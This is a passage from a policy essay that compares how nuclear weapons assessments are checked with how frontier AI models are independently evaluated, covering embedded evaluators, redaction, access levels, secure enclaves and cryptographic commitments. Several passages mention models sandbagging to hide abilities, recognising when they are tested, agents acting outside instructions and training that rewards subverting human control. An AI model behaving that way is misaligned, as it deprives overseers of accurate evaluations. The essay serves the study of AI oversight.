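The tests applied two sets of methods to the same model, as INWAP does for a warhead. But if one institute's hacking tasks are harder than the other's, different scores do not mean that either made a mistake. The institutes could learn more by separately running the same set of tasks, each with its own prompts and tools. A gap between the two scores would show how much the results depend on elicitation. They would also have to agree on definitions first, since the weapons laboratories reported different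 QMU ratios for reasons unrelated to the warheads.

Since then the public has learnt less about how far the two institutes agree. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, for example, mentioned analyses by both but left out their findings. The American centre's reported ties to the White House make the British institute more useful as a check, because no American official can tell the British staff what to conclude. The British institute still depends on American companies to hand over their models, which might make it reluctant to offend them.

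The United States and Britain already exchange information on nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, and experts from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment take part in some of the American laboratories' reviews, including the one that caught Sandia's error. NNSA could invite these experts to write their own questions for an AI model and grade the answers without first seeing the American results.

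### Rivalry, antitrust law and clearances

Rivals can review each other honestly. Los Alamos and Livermore competed intensely for new weapons throughout the Cold War and now check each other every year. But the same customer pays both labs, and INWAP keeps money out of the reviews. AI companies compete for millions of customers, so each can gain by publicising a rival's faults. Each also has a reason to withhold its best tests, because sharing them would help the rival improve. Companies could copy INWAP's order of events by reporting privately to the other company, giving its scientists time to answer, and then publishing a summary on a date fixed beforehand. Without the published summary, outsiders would have no more grounds for confidence than before.

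Competition law may also make companies cautious. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

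The suit is about slowing development, not testing, so it is a weak reason to give up exercises like the one in 2025. Testing a competitor's released model and publishing the result looks more like a product review than a conspiracy. The legal risk is probably greater before release, when testers would learn what a rival is about to sell and when. It is probably greatest if competitors agree that a certain test result would oblige all of them to hold a model back. A government institute could reduce this risk by testing each company's model separately and telling each company only about its own results.

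For classified tests, the shortage of people is a bigger obstacle than the law. A good tester needs to know where real weapons programmes went wrong, how to get the best out of a language model, and where each kind of classified information may be discussed. Few people have all of this knowledge and a clearance. NNSA could probably get a second team most easily from the laboratories it already has. Los Alamos and Livermore could each write a set of questions, test the same version of Claude without seeing the other's results, and then meet to explain any differences. Both would still depend on NNSA's view of the threat, so a British team would add more independence than a third American one.

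These teams could still all be wrong in the same way. A model that sandbags may do so for every team that tests it, and teams that use the same published elicitation methods will tend to overlook the same abilities.

AI evaluators can measure this problem, which the weapons laboratories can hardly do. A developer could train models to hide harmless abilities that appear only in response to a certain phrase or tool, then ask two teams to find them. Suppose each team misses a fifth of 50 hidden abilities. Both teams would miss about two of the same abilities if their errors were independent, and about four if 30% of each team's misses had a shared cause. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With 500 hidden abilities, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and the organisers could estimate fairly well how much confidence the second team's agreement should add. They could publish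 that estimate without revealing anything about a weapon.

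## Outside reviewers with access to secret evidence

NNSA pays both design laboratories, so when one checks the other, the reviewers still work for the agency whose weapons they are judging. To get a more independent view, the government also uses cleared reviewers, who are experts from outside the assessed organisation with permission to see the classified evidence. Some of them publish as much of their conclusions as secrecy allows. AI companies have also begun to give outside reviewers access to secrets, but the rules and the kinds of secrets are different.

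### Who the reviewers are and who can silence them

JASON, which reviewed QMU for NNSA, is a group of about 70 people, mostly academic scientists, who choose its new members. An agency that wants a study sets the questions and pays for the work. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit contractor, provides the classified rooms and computers and handles the members' security arrangements.

For the QMU study, NNSA asked Eardley and colleagues in 2004, among other things, whether the laboratories had a process for finding enough of the ways a warhead could fail. Both design laboratories briefed the group. It set out its argument in an unclassified report that named every contributor, and discussed NNSA's particular problems in a short classified appendix. But according to the title page, even the unclassified part could go only to NNSA, its laboratories and the Defense Department, and anyone else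 had to apply to NNSA. JASON's customer therefore controlled who could read its conclusions. Another customer, the Department of Agriculture, refused a Freedom of Information Act request for a JASON report, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The National Academies have more control over what they publish. They appoint the committee, whose members serve unpaid, and federal law stops the sponsoring agency from managing the committee's work. The agency still usually pays for the study, often because Congress has ordered it, and arranges access to the secrets. It can remove classified material from the public report but cannot rewrite the conclusions. The classified material goes into an annex for people with clearances. Members of Congress are among the intended readers, and the summary of the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties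 Methodology* (2009) describes the book as a guide for congressional oversight.

GAO is the reviewer most independent of the government, because Congress funds it and its head serves a single 15-year term. It has a legal right to see agency records, and it prints the agency's objections alongside its own findings. But its staff are mainly auditors, and intelligence agencies have long disputed how much of their work it may examine. That would matter if Congress asked GAO to examine the NSA's benchmark for AI models.

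Strategic Command, which would fire nuclear weapons in a war, has its own advisers, mostly retired weapons scientists and officers. Every year they hear the laboratories' case for each warhead and tell the commander how convincing they find it. They probably understand the evidence better than any other outsiders, but they learnt their trade from the people they are questioning, and the public never sees their report.

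| Reviewers | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they see | What can hold back their findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Existing members | The agency that wants the study | Briefings and classified data from the agency | The agency's control of distribution |
| National Academies | The Academies | Usually the reviewed agency | Classified briefings and documents | Security review |
| GAO | GAO | Congress | Agency records | Security review |
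| Strategic Command's advisers | Defense Department | Defense Department | The laboratories' classified assessments | The whole report is secret |

The executive branch controls access to nuclear weapons secrets, so it has some say over who can serve on any of these bodies. Even a well-qualified critic cannot join without a clearance.

### Two judgements that changed

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists how safe US nuclear warheads were. Sidney Drell was a long-standing government adviser, John Foster had once directed Livermore, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They reported that, for some warheads, new three-dimensional simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than experts had believed. The laboratories had run the simulations, and the panel added a public judgement from people whose jobs did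 not depend on the answer.

The three reviewers also questioned the design of the Navy's Trident II missile. Its W88 warheads used a conventional explosive that an accident could set off more easily than the newer kind, and they were placed around a rocket stage whose propellant could also detonate. The Navy kept the design, which shows that outsiders can correct an estimate without having the power to make anyone act on it.

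JASON's work on plutonium had a larger effect on policy. Nobody had seen plutonium older than a few decades, and NNSA had assumed that a warhead's plutonium core would last 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research on ageing and concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years. This greatly weakened the argument for rushing to build a large factory to make new ones. The laboratories had again done the experiments, but they stood to gain from new production, and a long estimate was easier to believe once people with no such interest had endorsed it.

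In 2019 JASON was less reassuring. It complained that research on ageing had not had enough priority and urged the government to restart production as soon as possible, as insurance. The two judgements are compatible, because a minimum lifetime is an extrapolation that needs continued testing. But a politician who quoted the 2006 figure in 2019 would have misrepresented the reviewers' current view. A public summary should therefore include its date and some indication of what would make it obsolete.

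### A dispute that outsiders could not settle

In the mid-2000s Richard Morse, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, argued publicly that the W76 warhead might fail. He was concerned about the radiation case, a thin metal shell that helps channel energy from the primary to the secondary. If the case broke up too soon, the secondary would not work properly. Government and laboratory experts insisted the warhead was reliable.

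The two-team check of 1996 and 1997 should have helped, but the test data and the dimensions of the warhead's case were secret. One experienced scientist disagreed with several others, and the public had no way to compare their evidence. The number of experts on each side was a poor guide, because most of the warhead's defenders worked for the institutions that had designed, certified or bought it.

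A signed finding on the disputed point would have been more useful than general assurances. Cleared reviewers could have said, without revealing the case's design, whether any successful full test had used a case like those in the deployed warheads, and whether Morse's objection applied to it. Even if the reviewers had disagreed, the public would have learnt that the doubt was reasonable.

### How secure JASON is

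In the spring of 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract, and the office responsible would not discuss the reason, the Federation of American Scientists reported. NNSA stepped in to keep the group going for a year. On 3 May members of both parties in both houses of Congress protested that losing JASON could damage national security, the Federation also reported. By December Congress had directed the Defense Department to make a new arrangement with JASON, and expected a different Pentagon office to manage it (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

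JASON survived being dropped by one office partly because it had also worked for other customers, including NNSA, the CIA and the Census Bureau, so that office could not close it alone. An evaluator with only one client could be forced to close if that client dropped it.

The next contract, awarded to MITRE in 2021, was worth up to $47 million. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists 27 August 2026 as the last day for ordering work under it. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to run the programme after that date, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The Pentagon planned to consider only government-funded research centres and similar centres at universities, because it wanted unbiased research. The notice is good evidence that the Pentagon meant JASON to continue, but the group still depends on a contract that comes up for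 renewal every few years.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. On 13 October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies, worried about trade secrets, had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced terms that gave up some of that control.

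Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six people from METR would have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

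OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, each for a particular job. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which let OpenAI ask for delays as well as redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

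METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, will help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is useful for safety, but outsiders should not treat it as an audit.

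Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

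This last rule is stricter than it sounds, because an employee's remark is most valuable when it contradicts the official account, and that is when the company has the least reason to confirm it. A GAO auditor who hears such a remark can demand the records, whereas Apollo has to find the evidence within the access OpenAI has granted.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, has published its terms in the most detail. The nonprofit said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it.

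| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of an employee on a risk team | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Mainly alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
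| Payment | None for METR's first assessment; free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

Transluce's restriction may hide the most important findings, because a company's newest model can do damage before anyone outside has heard of it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take a dispute there. This is a little like the classified annex of an Academies report, except that Congress can read a classified annex, while the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

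### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR's first assessment shows how redaction can affect an outside review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

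METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could have helped other developers speed up. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

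That table is the most useful part for a reader who cannot see the evidence, because it shows which conclusions rest on public data and which have to be taken on trust. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A different reviewer might therefore have reached another conclusion from the same files, and outsiders cannot check how different it would have been.

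Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, responded on 4 December in a reply titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

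Despite Anthropic's candour, the published account of its research is in one respect harder for the committee to check than the laboratories' account of a warhead. Legislators have ways to read nuclear weapons secrets in a closed room, but they can see an AI company's trade secrets only if the company agrees or a law compels it to share them.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this disagreement.

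Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR is also small. Its published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that it is not too close to the company to criticise it, but Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because Anthropic can end its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

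Reviewers' financial ties to the developer are a separate problem. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture would have reason to hesitate before embarrassing a partner in a programme of that size, even though it is large enough to survive without Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

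### None of them is a cleared reviewer for weapons tests

The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention classified threat data. The work at OpenAI covers how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour, and METR's first reports on Anthropic cover automated research, so none of this requires knowledge of how to build a bomb.

An outside evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would see only the summary of nuclear results that NNSA gives the company, which would not show whether NNSA had asked good questions. METR could still confirm that Anthropic had described the summary honestly and had not released a model before receiving it, and both facts would be worth publishing.

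A reviewer of the nuclear tests needs both clearance from the government and access to the model from the developer. So far, different people seem to have each. The embedded evaluators can study the model closely but do not know which answers would be dangerous. NNSA's experts do know, but nobody has said publicly how much access they have to the model.

### How much access a reviewer needs

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. At the first, evaluators can ask a model questions and read its answers, but know little about how the developer built it. At the second, they also get substantial technical information and a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. At the third, they can examine the model completely, train it further, and know how the developer trained and tested it. Charnock and colleagues suggest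 the first level for a minor update, and the third for a large jump in ability or when a release decision depends on the result. A test of a model's nuclear risks that is supposed to influence its release would qualify for the third level.

The difference can be large when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose that a model gives a correct answer to a sensitive question once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times and only reads the replies will miss it with probability

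0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular answer without waiting for that answer to appear. But the evaluator has to know which answer to look for, and in the case of nuclear weapons, only people with security clearances know that. Someone who wanted to exploit the answer would also have trouble recognising it, unless they could try it out.

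Deeper access also carries risks. A person who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. This could already happen with METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The remedies they list include accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors may read documents but not remove them, and logs of who opened which file. The weapons laboratories are used to such measures, so security is a weak objection to letting a few more cleared people see an AI model at a secure site.

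Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to see a model before it is finished. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company months before release, much depends on the company's own monitoring, and the final model may recognise that it is being tested. The first two points matter less for weapons knowledge, since the main danger comes from strangers who use the released model. The third applies fully, and reviewers who had watched a model's scores rise through training would be more likely to notice a suspicious fall at the end.

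The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn such requirements into a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the features they are testing. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the European Union's code of practice for AI developers specifies when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator can therefore meet the standard in good faith with very different access arrangements.

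AEF-1 is more valuable as a disclosure form. Transluce will use it to report the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. NNSA could use the same form for its tests of Claude and include anything the developer refused NNSA's testers.

### Research centres as a check on the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps to set the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed adding an assessor that works for neither the NSA nor the developers. The Defense Department would assign this role to one or more federally funded research and development centres, which are private institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu named four candidates, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and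 Carnegie Mellon University.

The proposal is practical because the centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines the service and government officials make the final decision. Cloud companies generally hire their own FedRAMP assessors, which creates a conflict of interest that Liu's version would remove.

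It would do less about the other conflict, which is that the centres already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would be reviewing. Liu counts this as an advantage, and it would help with speed. But the NSA is the main customer of the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, so the centre's staff would have to tell an important sponsor if its test was badly designed. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* praises such centres in general for being both aligned with government priorities and objective, but an assessor of government work can't always be both.

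The weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and Congress has still repeatedly sent outsiders to review their work. A centre that assessed the NSA's benchmark would need similar protection. The simplest form would be to choose a centre whose main sponsor is an agency other than the NSA, and to let it send its findings directly to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees.

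Liu would leave the final decision with government officials. That is reasonable, since they answer for national security, but it means that the NSA could ignore its assessor without anyone outside knowing. To make this visible, the NSA could publish each year how many models the assessor examined and how often the director reached a different decision. If the director had done so in 5 of 12 cases, Congress would have good reason to ask for an explanation in private. Outsiders would still have to wonder whether the assessor was agreeing too easily if there were no differences in all 12.

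An assessor that only applied the NSA's threshold would also miss a mistake in the threshold. It should be free to say if the benchmark tests the wrong skills. It should also give the developer some feedback, because, as Tech Policy Press noted, a developer's staff may be unable to learn how their own model scored if they lack clearances. A cleared assessor could at least tell them which safeguards to strengthen, in words the NSA had approved.

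### What a public summary is worth

Most people will see only a page or two from a reviewer cleared to see the secret evidence. How much those pages should change their confidence in a safety claim depends on how likely they would have been to read the same thing if the claim were wrong.

Suppose again that a reader puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%, and a reviewer misses one in five such faults but never objects to a sound claim. One approval then lowers the reader's estimate to about 5%, as long as the reviewer has to publish the verdict whatever it is.

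Suppose the developer instead hires three such reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one favourable report. If the claim is faulty, the chance that at least one reviewer misses the fault is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The reader sees the same favourable report, but it now justifies much less confidence.

| What the reader sees | Chance that the claim has a serious fault |
|---|---|
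| No review | 20% |
| Approval from one reviewer who must publish either way | 5% |
| One approval that the developer picked from three reviews | 11% |
| Approval from one lenient reviewer who misses three faults in five | 13% |

Every number here is invented, but the order of the rows depends little on them. The right to publish matters more than it may seem, even when the reviewer expects to approve, because readers learn little from an approval if the reviewer could not have published a negative finding. Choosing a lenient reviewer does as much damage as hiding bad reports and is harder to detect.

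Who pays for a review matters mainly because the payer influences which reviewers are chosen again. NNSA pays for many of the studies that criticise it, and the Academies still told it that the laboratories' definitions of uncertainty were confusing. The Academies had other sponsors and a reputation to protect. A small evaluator that relied on one developer for most of its income would find it harder to make such a criticism. Free computing creates a milder dependence, though an evaluator that cannot work without it can still lose access.

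Reviewers who sign a summary put their reputations behind it, and readers learn more if the rules also allow dissent. If ten experts issue a single agreed text, outsiders can't tell whether all ten were satisfied or four of them gave way. Their agreement is stronger evidence that all ten were satisfied if each could have added a signed objection and none did. A dissenter can often be specific without revealing a secret, as METR was when it disputed whether Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold.

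The summary should also state what the reviewers did. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark where private evidence affected its conclusions, and it distinguished existing documents from staff's answers to its questions. For a nuclear test, reviewers with security clearances could say that they had read every question and regraded 60 randomly chosen answers without finding a mistake. By the rule of three, the error rate in the grading would then probably be below 3/60, or 5%. The reviewers' statement would let outsiders estimate the grading's reliability without giving attackers useful information.

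Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that expert summaries are a good basis for confidence. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify or refute. If experts do not yet agree on what counts as good evidence, the public mostly learns from an approval what one group believes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses the problem of imprecise claims by asking developers to state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify.

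Cotra's objection applies most strongly to claims about how a model will behave. It applies less to a test of nuclear knowledge, because a weapons designer can tell whether an answer is right, and two designers who graded it separately would probably agree. Designers would be less able to judge how much a right answer would help a real weapons programme, so the public should discount their confidence more heavily on that question.

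The time a review takes also limits what cleared reviewers can do. NNSA put its questions about QMU to JASON in the summer of 2004, and the report is dated March 2005. In that time an AI company may release several models. A committee of outsiders cannot review each one, but it could examine NNSA's whole method of testing AI every year or two, keeping the questions in a classified annex and publishing the reviewers' names, the scope of the review and any dissents. Embedded evaluators could then check that each new model had been tested by the method the committee examined.

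## Technical proofs that a secret test was run as claimed

An embedded evaluator without a clearance cannot tell whether NNSA gave a new model the questions that a committee approved a year earlier. NNSA may not know whether the developer handed over the model it plans to sell. The two sides can use cryptography to settle both questions without showing each other their secrets. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with warheads.

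### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors must check that the objects they are shown are not dummies, but a measurement precise enough to prove this would normally reveal the warheads' design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposed comparing each object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a missile in service. The inspectors would learn only whether the two match.

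A machine fires neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors, which would ordinarily produce something like an X-ray picture. Before the measurement, the host country secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture a real warhead would make. In an example with invented numbers, if 400 neutrons would get through a real warhead at one point, the host loads the detector there with a count of 600. Where 150 would get through, it loads 850. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. A dummy that lets 500 neutrons through at the first point produces a count of 1,100 there.

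The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors require the host to prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object they are checking. If the host loads one set to suit the warhead and the other to suit a dummy, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will use each set on the object it was meant for. The host's chance of escaping detection ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

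Even random variation could reveal a secret. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the host loaded exactly 600 every time, the total would vary by only about 20, the square root of 400, and inspectors could work out the 400 after enough measurements. The loaded counts therefore have to vary at random too, so that every total varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000.

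Experiments have since shown that the idea works on simple objects. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, told apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles, which left no electronics to tamper with. At MIT, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) used a different method. A beam of photons makes particular isotopes emit a recognisable signal, and a foil of secret composition disguises it. They could distinguish mock warheads from hoaxes, but neither team used a real warhead.

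The inspectors still need one warhead they know is real. If the country tricked them with a dummy, every matching dummy would also pass. The same limit applies to AI tests, since a proof that NNSA ran the approved test gives little reassurance if the test is poor.

### A fingerprint of the test

The least demanding of the tools is a cryptographic commitment. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. One common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or ten trillion years for a machine that tried a billion billion files a second.

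Suppose NNSA puts 200 questions, the answer key, the grading rules, a list of permitted tools and a score limit of 40 into one file, and publishes the file's fingerprint on 1 March. A model scores 43 on the test in April, which is too high for the developer to release it. If somebody then raised the limit to 45, the file would no longer match the fingerprint. A cleared reviewer with the original file can recalculate the fingerprint, and anyone can compare the result with the one published in March.

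Short secrets need extra protection. If NNSA published a fingerprint of the pass mark alone, an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. NNSA would therefore add a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until the reviewer needed it.

A dishonest agency could also publish ten fingerprints for ten different pass marks and later show the reviewer whichever suited it. Preventing this requires a public log that has one entry for each test and from which nobody can delete anything. An agency that commits to its tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, could do all this with almost no extra effort, but a commitment does not show that anyone ran the test.

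### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a program on secret data without letting even the computer's owner see inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses a key derived from these numbers to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation, and anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys afterwards.

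Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two balances, names the owner of the larger one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the signed fingerprint matches the program they have read, and only then enter their balances. An AI test could work the same way, with the developer entering a model and the evaluator entering questions.

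The AI case is harder because the code that runs a model contains trade secrets. The evaluator therefore cannot read all of it, and the hidden parts could copy the test questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose limiting the hidden parts to an agreed list of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers.

The nonprofit OpenMined, which writes software for this purpose, tried the approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology data set. The test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code, even though everybody was on the same call. Because the model and data were public, the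 trial could not show whether two organisations would trust an enclave with something valuable.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google did not see the model's responses either.

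The protection required more trust in Google than the name "double-blind" suggests. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all the code nor limit it to the agreed list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact version of the operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its user unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions. The pilot is good evidence that the method is practical, but it offered a weaker guarantee against a company determined to see the questions.

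AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and graded them outside the enclave, so the signature covers how the model produced the answers but not the grading. The technical report gives no score, number of prompts or running time, so outsiders learn that a test took place but little about how safe the model is.

### What an attested audit costs

The best public figures on cost come from an earlier prototype, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave signed a record, intended for publication in a log, that linked the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions.

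This type of enclave ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but this matches the published prices for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

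Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU. Part of the difference came from a smaller context, which limits how much text the model can take into account. In a weapons test, the same kind of compromise would lead an evaluator to underestimate the model's ability, even though the signature on the result was valid.

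Newer GPUs have removed much of this penalty. Google's pilot used an NVIDIA H100, which supports enclaves with a computing overhead that Trask and colleagues put at less than 5%. But one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them. Evaluators would need a cluster of enclaves with encrypted connections, which Trask and colleagues list as their next step. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

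Testing through an enclave is also awkward. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has had to be online at the same time. Good elicitation usually takes many rounds of trial and revision, and testers will probably try fewer changes to the code if both sides have to approve each one. CAISI and OpenMined are collaborating on research into evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, which might make the process quicker.

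### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can use mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer first commits to the model's weights, then proves that those weights produced a certain answer to a certain question. Anyone can check the proof, and with a good proof system, checking is far quicker than running the model.

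Checking can be quick because a random spot check exposes almost any false calculation. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, which mathematicians call matrices. Suppose that a developer says that

A = (1 2; 3 4) multiplied by B = (2 0; 1 3) gives C = (4 6; 10 12),

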